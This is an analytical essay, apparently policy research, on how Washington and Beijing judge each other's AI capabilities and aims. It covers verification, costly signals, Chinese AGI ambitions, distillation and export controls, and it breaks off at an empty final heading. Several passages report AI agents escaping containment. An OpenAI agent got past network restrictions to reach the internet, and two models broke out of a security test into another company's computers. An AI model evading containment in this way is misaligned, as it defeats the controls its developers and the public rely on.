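Analysts can find a large data centre in satellite images and estimate its computing power from its electricity use. They can also use sales and production figures to estimate how many advanced chips a country has, since few companies make them. But they can't easily tell what the chips are doing. Suppose a firm has 100,000 chips and uses 20,000 to train its next model and the rest to serve customers. If it moved another 40,000 to training, it would triple its training effort without building anything, and its electricity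 use might hardly change.

The building is even weaker evidence of intentions, because security seekers and exploitative states would both want it, if only for the good of the economy. Suppose US officials think there is a 50% chance that China is a security seeker, and then photograph a huge new data centre. If 95% of security seekers and 98% of exploitative states would build one, the officials should lower their estimate only to 49%.

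Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) broadly agree, in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, that traditional arms control suits AI badly. Two of them, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, argue that nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and needs infrastructure that others can observe, whereas civilian and military AI are deeply entangled and often do exactly the same thing. To check how a country was using AI, inspectors would need to see its commercial and military secrets.

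Inspection is also riskier with AI than with missiles. An inspector can count silos without acquiring a missile, but a trained model is a computer file, and anyone who copies it has the capability itself.

Estimates of an AI programme also go out of date faster. American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers stayed accurate for a year or two, partly because silos take a long time to build. Data centres are slow to build too, but a better training method can improve the models that existing ones produce, and a foreign government may not hear of it for months.

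A government might therefore fear that its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage when it isn't. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection, doubts that AGI would let one nuclear power safely disarm another. The task is enormously complicated, nobody could rehearse it realistically, and the defender could use decoys or keep its systems off networks. But Karl Mueller points out that what leaders believe matters more than what is technically possible. Some Americans feared a Soviet first strike in the late 1950s, though the force they feared still had only four missiles in 1961.

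### The models that outsiders haven't tested

In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than those they sold to the public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. A foreign analyst who tested only the released models would have underestimated both companies.

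The analyst would still have known that stronger models existed. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Anyone with enough training can check a proof, so it is convincing evidence of ability no matter who produces it.

A country could fake a demonstration of an autonomous weapon much more easily than a language model that foreigners can use. The AI researcher Missy Cummings, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns that a country could pretend to have made an advance and so lead its rivals to spend heavily on trying to copy something that may be impossible.

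A laboratory can prove that it has a capability by using it in public, but it has no similar way to prove that it has nothing stronger. Iraq had the same problem after it destroyed its weapons. The problem is worse for AI because a model takes up no more room than the drives that store it.

The difficulty also affects proposals to limit AI. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better, and he expected new "transformative capabilities" once the logarithm of the score fell to about 0.68–0.7.

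*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) argues that the companies' scores are not directly comparable. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 900 on the logarithmic scale. If the first divides the passage into 1,200 tokens and the second into 1,500, their errors per token are 0.75 and 0.60. Only the second would have crossed a limit of 0.7, although it is no better than the first.

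Measuring the error per word would largely solve this problem. But a developer that wanted to hide its progress could still hand over an older model, so an inspector would also need to know that the model tested was the developer's strongest. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea of shared limits on 30 November, but Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say who would check whether laboratories complied.

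### Could Beijing have confirmed OpenAI's pause?

On 20 September 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was training found a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them that involved tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI planned to resume after confirming that the gap was closed and testing the system further.

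OpenAI's pause in training frontier models changed hardly anything that was visible from outside. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers kept running. A Chinese analyst watching the company's data centres would have seen them still serving customers. The analyst could not have known whether OpenAI had left the remaining chips idle or was using them to train slightly weaker models, as the pause allowed. OpenAI also decided for itself when the pause could end.

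The announcement was still somewhat credible, because OpenAI was admitting an embarrassing failure and its employees might have told reporters if it had lied. Suppose a Chinese analyst initially thought OpenAI was equally likely to stop or to carry on in secret, and that a company would announce a pause 95% of the time if it had stopped and 30% of the time if it hadn't. After the announcement, the analyst should think it 76% likely that the pause was real.

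Beijing would learn something about OpenAI from the pause, but very little about the United States. The company had its own pressing reason to stop, because it had lost control of an agent. It said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but even a government that meant to exploit a lead in AI would want its leading company to fix such a problem.

American officials had not ordered the pause. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a general slowdown, but President Trump opposed one. That same week he told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" and would keep its lead over China (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Beijing had to decide whose words mattered more, and the president has much more power than the company heads over what the country does with AI.

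Companies can also have several motives at once. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that competition drives progress, that countries have a growing stake in the most capable systems, and that humanity must keep control. A Chinese official could quote it as evidence of either national ambition or caution. OpenAI also says it will advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, but it cannot commit the American government to any of them.

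Beijing could misread an American company's race for customers as a national plan to dominate China, much as American analysts mistook Soviet factories' surplus missiles for part of a war plan. It could also misread a company's caution as a change in American policy.

### Which signals could a hostile state fake?

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, examines how governments and companies can make their intentions in AI believable. The report, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes costly signals as statements or actions that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it breaks its word.

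That definition leaves open whether a hostile state would pay more than a peaceful one. The last column applies that test to the four kinds of signal that CSET describes:

| Kind of signal | Examples in AI | Could a hostile state send it? |
|---|---|---|
| *Tying hands*: making a public commitment | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, promises to test models | Easily, if it can break the promise in secret |
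| *Sunk costs*: paying at the start | Licensing rules, large testing facilities | Usually, because it also wants AI that works |
| *Instalment costs*: continuing to pay later | Lasting verification, accounting for chips in data centres | With difficulty, if foreigners can check |
| *Reducible costs*: paying first and recovering some of the cost | Models whose workings people can understand, work on standards | Usually, because it would get the benefits too |

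A promise constrains a government only if someone can punish it for breaking the promise. CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023) reports that Daniels discussed President Biden's executive order on responsible AI use in a December 2023 article about clear signals. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The order may have sincerely reflected what Biden wanted, but it was a poor guide to what the United States would do two years later.

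Testing facilities are a weak sign of intent for a different reason. A peaceful state would build them to prevent accidents, but an aggressive one would build them too, to make sure its weapons worked. Both would also benefit from models that are easier to understand.

Accounting for chips looks most promising because it resembles counting missiles. A state that secretly planned to race ahead would lose more by letting foreigners track its chips than a state with no such plan. But the count would have to be very accurate. Suppose a country has a million advanced chips and hides 5% of them. If training a leading model takes 100,000 chips, the hidden 50,000 are too few, but they would be enough if better methods halved the number needed within a year. Hiding 5% of a large missile force would hardly upset the balance, and the hidden missiles would be no more significant a year later.

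Even a perfect count of chips would not show what each one was for. Vaynman and Volpe suggest addressing this by making military AI recognisable. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and set standards for military systems, such as distinct hardware or watermarks that others could verify. Companies would have reasons to join, including government contracts and access to valuable markets. The standards could help honest governments avoid misunderstandings, for example over whether a system was part of a weapon. But a state that wanted to cheat could run military work on an unmarked civilian model.

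Companies can send signals too, and CSET examines how they do so when developing and releasing language models. Anthropic, for example, delayed releasing its first Claude model until another company had released a similar product. It gave up possible revenue, and anyone could see that Claude wasn't on sale. But a delayed release shows only that a company is careful about selling a model. A rival government worries at least as much about what the company, or its government, does with the model before release.

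According to CSET, matching messages from officials and company leaders can make a commitment more credible. In September 2026, their messages clashed. Signals can also do unintended harm. By promoting "democratic AI", meaning AI that respects human rights and privacy, Washington shows some commitment to those values but may alienate partners who don't share them and invite charges of hypocrisy. Chinese officials might also see the promotion as a campaign against China, which would make it a poor way to reassure them.

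### The case that AI is easier to read

Even so, each government can learn things about the other's AI that Cold War analysts would have envied. Researchers in both countries publish papers. Unlike Soviet missile engineers, many Chinese researchers also study in the United States and then work there. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported a few years ago that more than 85% of Chinese doctoral students in the United States intended to stay and did so.

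Several leading Chinese developers publish *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. An American laboratory can test such a model thoroughly, whereas analysts in the 1960s had to infer what a Soviet missile could do from photographs and test flights.

Commercial AI firms disclose details of their work that no Soviet missile institute gave American newspapers, because the firms have to advertise and their employees talk to journalists. Four days after OpenAI announced its pause, the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported that the company's monitoring system had raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers had received it three minutes later. OpenAI has also published perplexity scores for its models.

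This openness makes AI easier to read than a missile programme in one respect, because a rival can learn roughly what the other side's published technology can do. It helps much less with intentions, because papers and released models show what researchers chose to share, not what a government would do with a large lead. By the late 1960s Washington could count Soviet missiles quite well but still didn't know what they were for. A rival watching an AI programme faces the same problem, and is also less certain that it has seen everything the other side has built.

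In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when states can easily misjudge each other's capabilities and aims. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer because rivals would come to share an understanding of the risks. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed itself is the danger because competitors already cut corners on safety and security. The editors add that competitive pressure may make transparency less likely.

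Recent events give more support to Brundage and the editors. AI has advanced quickly, and there is a large gap between what the American companies have and what outsiders can test. Mills reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only, which could widen the gap. They are worried about safety, but the Chinese government would see American companies withholding their most powerful technology and would have to guess why.

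## How well does Washington read Beijing's aims in AI?

American officials and analysts have read Beijing's aims in AI in two main ways. Some believe China is racing to build AGI so that it can dominate the world. Others believe it mainly wants AI to strengthen its economy, and wants to stop depending on foreign technology. The two groups are partly answering different questions, although they often argue as if one of them had to be wrong. A government could, for example, want to dominate its neighbours without caring about AGI.

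### The case that China is racing

In its November 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made funding a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but the commission had published no evidence for this. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* points out that the 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States build it.

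Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, gave a broader reason in an interview with Axios (2025). He said AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed", and that the United States had to get there first. His argument did not depend on evidence about China. In May 2025 he told a Washington audience that he assumed China's "best is behind the curtain", and that Americans should assume so "at all times" (The Washington Times, 2025).

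Kuiken may be right that China hides its best work, since American companies also keep their strongest models unreleased. But anyone who always assumes this can never learn that China is not racing. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing has a secret state programme to build AGI, and an 80% chance that outsiders would notice such a programme, because it would need so many chips and engineers. If nobody notices one, the analyst's estimate should fall to 8%. If the analyst instead assumes that the programme would always stay hidden, the estimate will remain at 30% however long outsiders search.

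The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by announcing a race for "global dominance" in AI, but it contains almost no analysis of Beijing's aims. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, complain that it mentions China only twice and ignores the country's political goals. Not all of Trump's advisers thought of the race as a race to AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes one of them, Sriram Krishnan, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then the White House's lead AI official, said that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology. By that definition, a Chinese company that sells cheap models abroad is in the race whether or not it wants AGI.

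Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, make a more careful hawkish case. They infer China's aims in AI from its aims elsewhere. They believe Beijing wants to overturn the existing world order, is planning to invade Taiwan, and has long taken the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations. They also cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's programming agent to attack about thirty targets. The agent did 80–90% of the work, and about four of the intrusions succeeded. A few months earlier, Premier Li Qiang had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization to help govern the technology.

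Dodge and Hochberg think Beijing promotes international rules for AI because it intends to break them and because slowing everyone down would help China, which is behind. The second point is a good reason to treat Chinese proposals for limits as weak evidence of Beijing's aims, since a trailing state would gain from a slowdown whether it was peaceful or not. The first point is harder to test, because an offer to negotiate is taken as evidence of bad faith, and a refusal would look no better. Moscow did sign the Biological Weapons Convention and cheat, but Gorbachev's troop cuts were real, and American officials who assumed otherwise misread him. Espionage is also weaker evidence of a state's aims than it seems, because a frightened state has as much reason to spy as an aggressive one.

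### The case that China wants AI for its economy

In the 2026 Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, the China analyst Kyle Chan describes the Chinese as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He means that they take AI very seriously and want it in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, but AGI is not their overriding goal. In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that there was no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Communist Party judges a technology by what it can do for the Party's economic, political and social goals within about five years.

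Some testimony from China supports this. An AI expert from a leading Chinese university told a meeting in Tokyo that some people in China were interested in AGI, but that the idea was not driving Party policy or most private investment (Kulacki 2025, *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*). This is only modest evidence, because the expert was speaking to foreigners and Kulacki does not name him.

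Not all analysts who dislike the word "race" think China is relaxed about the competition. David Edelman, a former White House official who appeared on the podcast with Chan, said that American politicians mostly use the race to justify policies they already favour, but he thought the race was "more baked into the dynamic in China".

This reading also comes from fewer analysts than the number of articles suggests. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article, which quotes both Sheehan and Chan. Several articles that rely on the same few experts should count for less than several independent investigations.

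### China's plans, and how to translate them

Americans who believe in an AI race with China often quote a 2017 plan from the State Council, China's cabinet. The plan aimed to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030 and set a target of one trillion yuan for the size of the AI industry. Obsolete compares that target with recent market forecasts and concludes that the State Council had ordinary industrial growth in mind. The plan does show that Beijing wanted to lead the world in AI. But officials wrote it five years before ChatGPT appeared, so it is a poor guide to what they now think about AGI.

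China's main current AI policy is called "AI Plus", after the "Internet Plus" policy of 2015. According to Transformer, AI Plus is meant to spread AI through the economy, partly to cope with an ageing population, and does not mention AGI or superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at everything). The five-year plan that began in 2026 includes a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes this cautious phrase as a sign that the government has not committed to any particular approach.

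The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is hard to translate because 通用 means "general-purpose" or "in general use". A Chinese reader could take the term to mean versatile AI that is useful in many industries, while an American who sees "AGI" in a translation of the plan may imagine something much more dramatic.

Still, the Chinese term can also refer to AI escaping human control. 钟言 (2026) uses it when reporting Elon Musk's fear that this might happen once AGI arrives. The commentary, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), appeared on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. The wording of the five-year plan therefore fits either reading.

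Chinese writers may also distinguish between ideas that Americans treat as one. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, described AGI as a tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence, and superintelligence as a "life-like entity" that people might not understand or control. An official who shared his view could fund AGI research while opposing superintelligence. But Zeng was giving his own opinion, even though the interviewer came from the Party's main newspaper.

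The word 安全 is also ambiguous, because it means both "safety" and "security". When Chinese officials promise to make AI 安全, they may mean preventing accidents, keeping out hackers or protecting the Party. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay warning that AI could threaten the Party's hold on power, according to The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026). An American who heard only that he was worried about AI safety would badly misunderstand him.

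### The companies that say they want AGI

Chinese companies have been much less cautious than the government. In 2025 the head of Alibaba, Eddie Wu, said that AGI "now appears to be a certainty" and would be only the starting point for superintelligence, according to AI Snack Bytes' *While US Is Chasing AGI, China is Building ASI (aka AI Plus)*. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) notes that such statements challenge the common belief that China cares only about practical uses of AI.

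More evidence came in 2026. Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) cites a leaked transcript of a private meeting with investors in May, which shows that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI. In July Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, told employees in an internal letter about a new research programme (TechNode, *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research*, 2026). He later called *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI improves the process used to build AI, a critical path to AGI, but thought it would make human oversight harder (Li, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, 2026).

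Wu was speaking in public for a company that sells computing power, so he had a commercial reason to sound ambitious. Liang's remarks are better evidence because he did not expect outsiders to read them, although ambition also appeals to investors. Tang's letter went to the people who would have to do the work. Together, these statements make it likely that several leading Chinese companies want AGI. The economist Martin Chorzempa seems to have been right when he told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI more seriously than most people think.

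But the companies do not speak for the government, and they have had far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion when Transformer's article appeared, whereas Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chan cited estimates that American spending on data centres would reach at least a trillion dollars in 2027. The Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, a step Transformer considers necessary for any serious state project to build AGI on the American model.

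This low spending is the best evidence against a Chinese crash programme, but it is weaker than it looks. American export controls limit how many advanced chips China can buy, so even a government that wanted to race might spend little. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Beijing has no interest in racing. If 90% of uninterested governments and 60% of interested but constrained ones would spend this little, the analyst should raise that estimate only to 60%.

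Analysts may also be looking for the wrong kind of project. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to develop gradually, through robots that learn from the physical world. Two of the most prominent, Zhu Songchun and Andrew Yao, argue that true AGI must have a body. If Beijing agrees, its investment in factory robots could be part of a route to AGI, though Americans usually take it as a sign that China is interested in something else. Qian thinks each country imagines AGI in terms of what it already has, chips in America and manufacturing in China, and so may not recognise what the other is building. This mirror imaging could cause Americans who believe the economic reading to miss a threat.

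### Theft or routine engineering?

*Distillation* means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains the new model to produce answers like the ones it gets back. The new model gains some of the stronger model's ability at a much lower cost.

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that the practice could weaken American chip controls because it lets Chinese developers build on their American rivals' work.

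An official in Washington may see distillation as theft and an engineer as routine work, and both would be partly right. Developers everywhere use the method, and it is not in itself illegal. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing products. Distillation by rival companies on the scale the agencies alleged would probably break those terms.

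AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that Chinese organisations were distilling American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. Many of these documents were public. People who write papers and patents about a technique probably don't regard it as a crime they need to hide, which suggests that many Chinese engineers see distillation as routine. But public documents can't show what companies did in secret.

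A company can use distillation to catch up cheaply, but it cannot distil a model that nobody has built yet. Chorzempa says that Chinese laboratories see themselves as "fast followers", who let the Americans solve the hardest problems and then build on the results. Obsolete reprints a second-hand account of similar attitudes from 2024. Steve Hsu, who has long warned Americans about China's scientific strength, came back from meetings in Shanghai and Beijing with the impression that people there felt no need to race, because they could catch up within a few years of any breakthrough.

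If the Chinese laboratories do see themselves as followers, American officials who mistake them for racers and launch a crash programme might speed up Chinese AI by giving the laboratories better models to copy. But a follower can still be dangerous if it stays close behind and uses what it copies for military purposes. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that Chinese military researchers had trained defence systems on the output of OpenAI and Anthropic models. That gives Washington a good reason to protect the models, but it doesn't show whether China would use its weapons to attack, because a state that only wanted security would want modern weapons too.

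American officials also have to judge whether an action reflects the Chinese government's aims or a company's. Six companies that want to compete with OpenAI have a commercial reason to distil its models, whatever Beijing wants. American analysts could mistake that motive for a state plan, as they did when Soviet factories built surplus missiles.

### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed banning or restricting exports of 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data and from AI agents that serve national defence, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Foreign customers could still use Chinese models over the internet.

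Global Times, a state-linked newspaper, quoted analysts who said the proposed changes to China's export controls were necessary for national security and that China now had technology worth protecting. The commerce ministry considered the revision routine and said it was not directed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), by contrast, presents the revision as part of the competition with Washington.

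The draft fits poorly with the view that Beijing sees AI as something like electricity. China's economic planners have made that comparison, but the ministries clearly think that some AI is too sensitive to share. The draft is also weak evidence of a race to AGI. Seventeen of the 40 technologies have nothing to do with AI (most concern solar power), which suggests that Beijing wants to protect its lead in several industries. The ministries would also let foreigners keep using Chinese models, which would protect a growing export business.

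### A warning about human survival

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), an essay by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). Qing Yuan wrote that the most advanced models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop goals that differed from what people expected and might even threaten human survival.

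jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language about such risks in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The warning includes the term 智能爆发, which usually means an "intelligence explosion", or AI improving itself very rapidly. Some Chinese readers take it more loosely, as a burst of progress. The danger to humanity is clear in either translation, because the rest of the sentence spells it out.

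*Qiushi* had already addressed the subject in July, when 钟言 wrote on its website about two OpenAI models that broke out of a security test and entered the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 钟言 called loss of control a real risk and blamed America's market-led approach for giving too little attention to safety. The November essay is still notable because the printed journal carries more authority than the website.

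What the essay reveals about policy is much less clear. *Qiushi* publishes writing that the Party leadership finds acceptable, but Qing Yuan signed without an official title and may not have been announcing a decision. The warning about survival is one sentence in a long essay, after passages on faked recordings of politicians and attacks on power grids. Qing Yuan did not ask anyone to slow down, and wanted governments to leave industry room to experiment. He or she also attacked "certain countries" for their export controls, and recommended starting international cooperation with less sensitive matters, such as disaster relief and climate warnings.

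An exploitative government could have published all of this, so it reveals little about Beijing's aims. The essay appeared three days before Xi met Trump, when Beijing had a reason to look responsible. But it was written in Chinese for a journal that Party officials read, and leaders who tell their own officials that AI could endanger humanity may find it slightly harder to ignore the danger later. The essay also does not fit neatly with Dodge and Hochberg's theory that Beijing mainly hopes to slow down the leading country. Its warning about human extinction would have been a good place to ask for a slowdown, but it does not ask for one.

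Chinese officials have also sent mixed messages. In September, after American AI executives talked publicly about the end of humanity, China rejected such warnings as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). At about the same time, the newspaper's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same dangers. The government may be preparing for a disaster while discouraging people from talking about it, but its officials may also disagree among themselves.

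### Who gains from the story of a race?

American companies helped spread the idea that China was racing to AGI, often while seeking funding or looser regulation. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that one official later concluded that the claim about China was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill on AI safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". When OpenAI advised the Trump administration on its Action Plan, it mentioned China more than 30 times and referred to it in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules.

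Companies have even used the race to support opposite policies, each recommending the one that suited its own business or beliefs. Anthropic argued that the United States should stay ahead by selling China fewer advanced chips. Nvidia, which makes the chips, said that America would win by sharing its technology with the world.

None of this proves that China isn't racing. A company with something to sell may still be telling the truth, and Transformer accepts that some of the people who talk about a race sincerely believe in it. But if a company would say that China was racing whether or not it was true, the company's claim should not change an official's estimate. The official needs evidence that does not depend on the company, and the commission's 2024 report provided none.

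Some supporters of the reassuring reading also stand to gain from it. Nvidia can sell more chips if Americans are less afraid of China, and Beijing would like Washington to lift its export controls. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supported some of the organisations that shaped Joe Biden's policy on China and AI, and has close links to Anthropic. The funder's connections, however, are mostly with people who disagree with the article it paid for.

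### Grading the readings

| American reading | Main evidence for it | Main weakness | Grade, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing has a crash programme to reach AGI first | Ambitious companies, a clause in the five-year plan | No sign of a central project or the money for one | Probably a false alarm |
| Leading Chinese companies want AGI | Statements in public, to investors and to staff | Ambition attracts money | Probably correct |
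| Beijing mainly wants economic use and self-reliance | AI Plus, spending on adoption | Shortage of chips may hide other aims | Mostly correct for 2025, less certain now |
| Beijing would exploit American restraint | Espionage, trade record, unauthorised distillation | A fearful state might do much the same | Unresolved |
| Beijing ignores the dangers of advanced AI | Its talk of "fearmongering" | The *Qiushi* essay, reported preparations | Wrong about its words, untested on its conduct |

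The fourth reading matters most for policy and has the weakest evidence. Analysts have worked hard to determine whether China wants AGI, but Washington could be certain of the answer and still not know how Beijing would respond if the United States held back.

### Have Beijing's aims changed since 2025?

The companies have changed most clearly. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese developers trying to catch up with Anthropic on self-improving AI. In November jacquesthibs reported that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". He thinks Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, though Wu's speech shows that at least one had gone further by 2025.

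The government has moved less, or at least less visibly. AI Plus did not mention AGI, and the five-year plan of March 2026 mentioned it in only one cautious phrase. In September, Sheehan, who had long argued that Beijing saw AI as a practical tool, told Thompson that AI was "far and away" the technology China's leaders cared about most. The draft export controls and the *Qiushi* essay followed within two months.

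These signs suggest that Beijing increasingly believes AI could be extremely powerful, but governments can draw opposite conclusions from that belief. If Chinese leaders take the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously, they might want to restrain AI everywhere or make sure that China controls it first. The *Qiushi* essay could be an early sign of either.

Analysts who were right about Beijing's aims in 2025 could therefore be wrong within a year or two. Moscow's intentions in Afghanistan changed within nine months in 1979. If Beijing decided to race for AGI, it would probably have to gather scarce chips from competing companies into one project. That would disrupt the companies' service to their customers, so foreigners might well hear about it. They would be less likely to notice a project that followed Zhu's and Yao's ideas, because it could grow inside the robot factories the government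 already funds.

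## How well does Beijing read Washington's aims in AI?

Chinese writers explain American AI policy in three main ways. Most say Washington wants to hold back China's development. Some add that American warnings about dangerous AI are a cover for this. Others think parts of the American government and industry really are afraid of the technology. Such fear is compatible with wanting to hold China back, and several Chinese writers accept both explanations.

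### What officials say

Chinese officials describe American chip restrictions in almost the same words each time. Asked on 12 November 2026 about reports that a Chinese university had bought restricted Nvidia chips, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she didn't know about the case, but that China opposed Washington's "overstretching of the concept of national security", according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). Five days later her colleague Guo Jiakun used nearly the same words about a new chip rule, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Spokespeople would probably say this whatever China's leaders privately thought, so these statements are weak evidence of what the leaders believe.

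Xi Jinping's own words are somewhat better evidence. In March 2023 he told business delegates in Beijing that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Chinese leaders seldom name the United States so directly, and he was speaking to a Chinese audience. But state media published the remark, and a leader facing a weak economy has reason to blame foreigners.

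*Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (2026), published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, concluded that Brian Mast and Scott Bessent were looking for an excuse to suppress Chinese technology. Mast, a Republican committee chairman, had called China the "supervillain" of global AI, and Bessent, the treasury secretary, had said that China overtaking the United States was the "biggest risk" in AI. But Bessent may have meant what he said. A government that mistakes a rival's fear for a pretext has raised a false alarm, because it will think the rival is acting out of ambition when the motive is mostly anxiety.

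### Scholars close to the government

Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution since 2019. Its deputy director, Xiao Qian, has written several articles on American aims. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026) reported that many people in China believe American talk of security is driven by an intent to contain their country. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, published in April, Xiao (2026) wrote that American concern about safety had not disappeared but was increasingly mixed with concern about national security.

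By September, Xiao saw signs that Washington was taking AI safety more seriously. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), she cited an executive order and a presidential memorandum from June. She also thought Washington was treating Chinese AI as a threat and adding restrictions.

Xiao wrote these articles in English and wants more dialogue, so she has a reason to sound moderate. But she criticised Beijing for not publishing clear aims for its AI talks with Washington, which suggests she wasn't just repeating an official line. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that Chinese intellectuals have considerable freedom to comment while the leadership has not settled its own view. Their writing is therefore some evidence of their own views, but weaker evidence of Xi's.

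Some of these scholars misread the United States in much the way Americans misread China. In a chapter of *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Tongji University professor Lu Chuanying writes that Washington began laying the groundwork for AGI in 2016, with an Obama administration report. But that report said general AI was at least decades away. Lu has read a later ambition into an old document, as Americans do when they treat China's 2017 plan as a blueprint for AGI.

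Lu also describes Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of data centres, as the cornerstone of an executive order that Joe Biden signed in January 2025. Stargate is a private project, which OpenAI and its partners announced a week after the order. Zhou Li (2026), in an essay for a Chinese reading society, also presents it as a project the American government is pushing. Both writers mistake a company's plan for a state plan, which is understandable because Trump announced the project at the White House.

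Trump has made such errors easier by renaming the technology. In October 2026 he declared that the White House would treat as an enemy anyone who kept saying "artificial intelligence" instead of "super intelligence". The chip rule that Guo criticised was officially about "American super intelligence technology". A Chinese official who took the name literally might think Washington was claiming to have AI that far surpassed people.

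### Writers who think the fear is real

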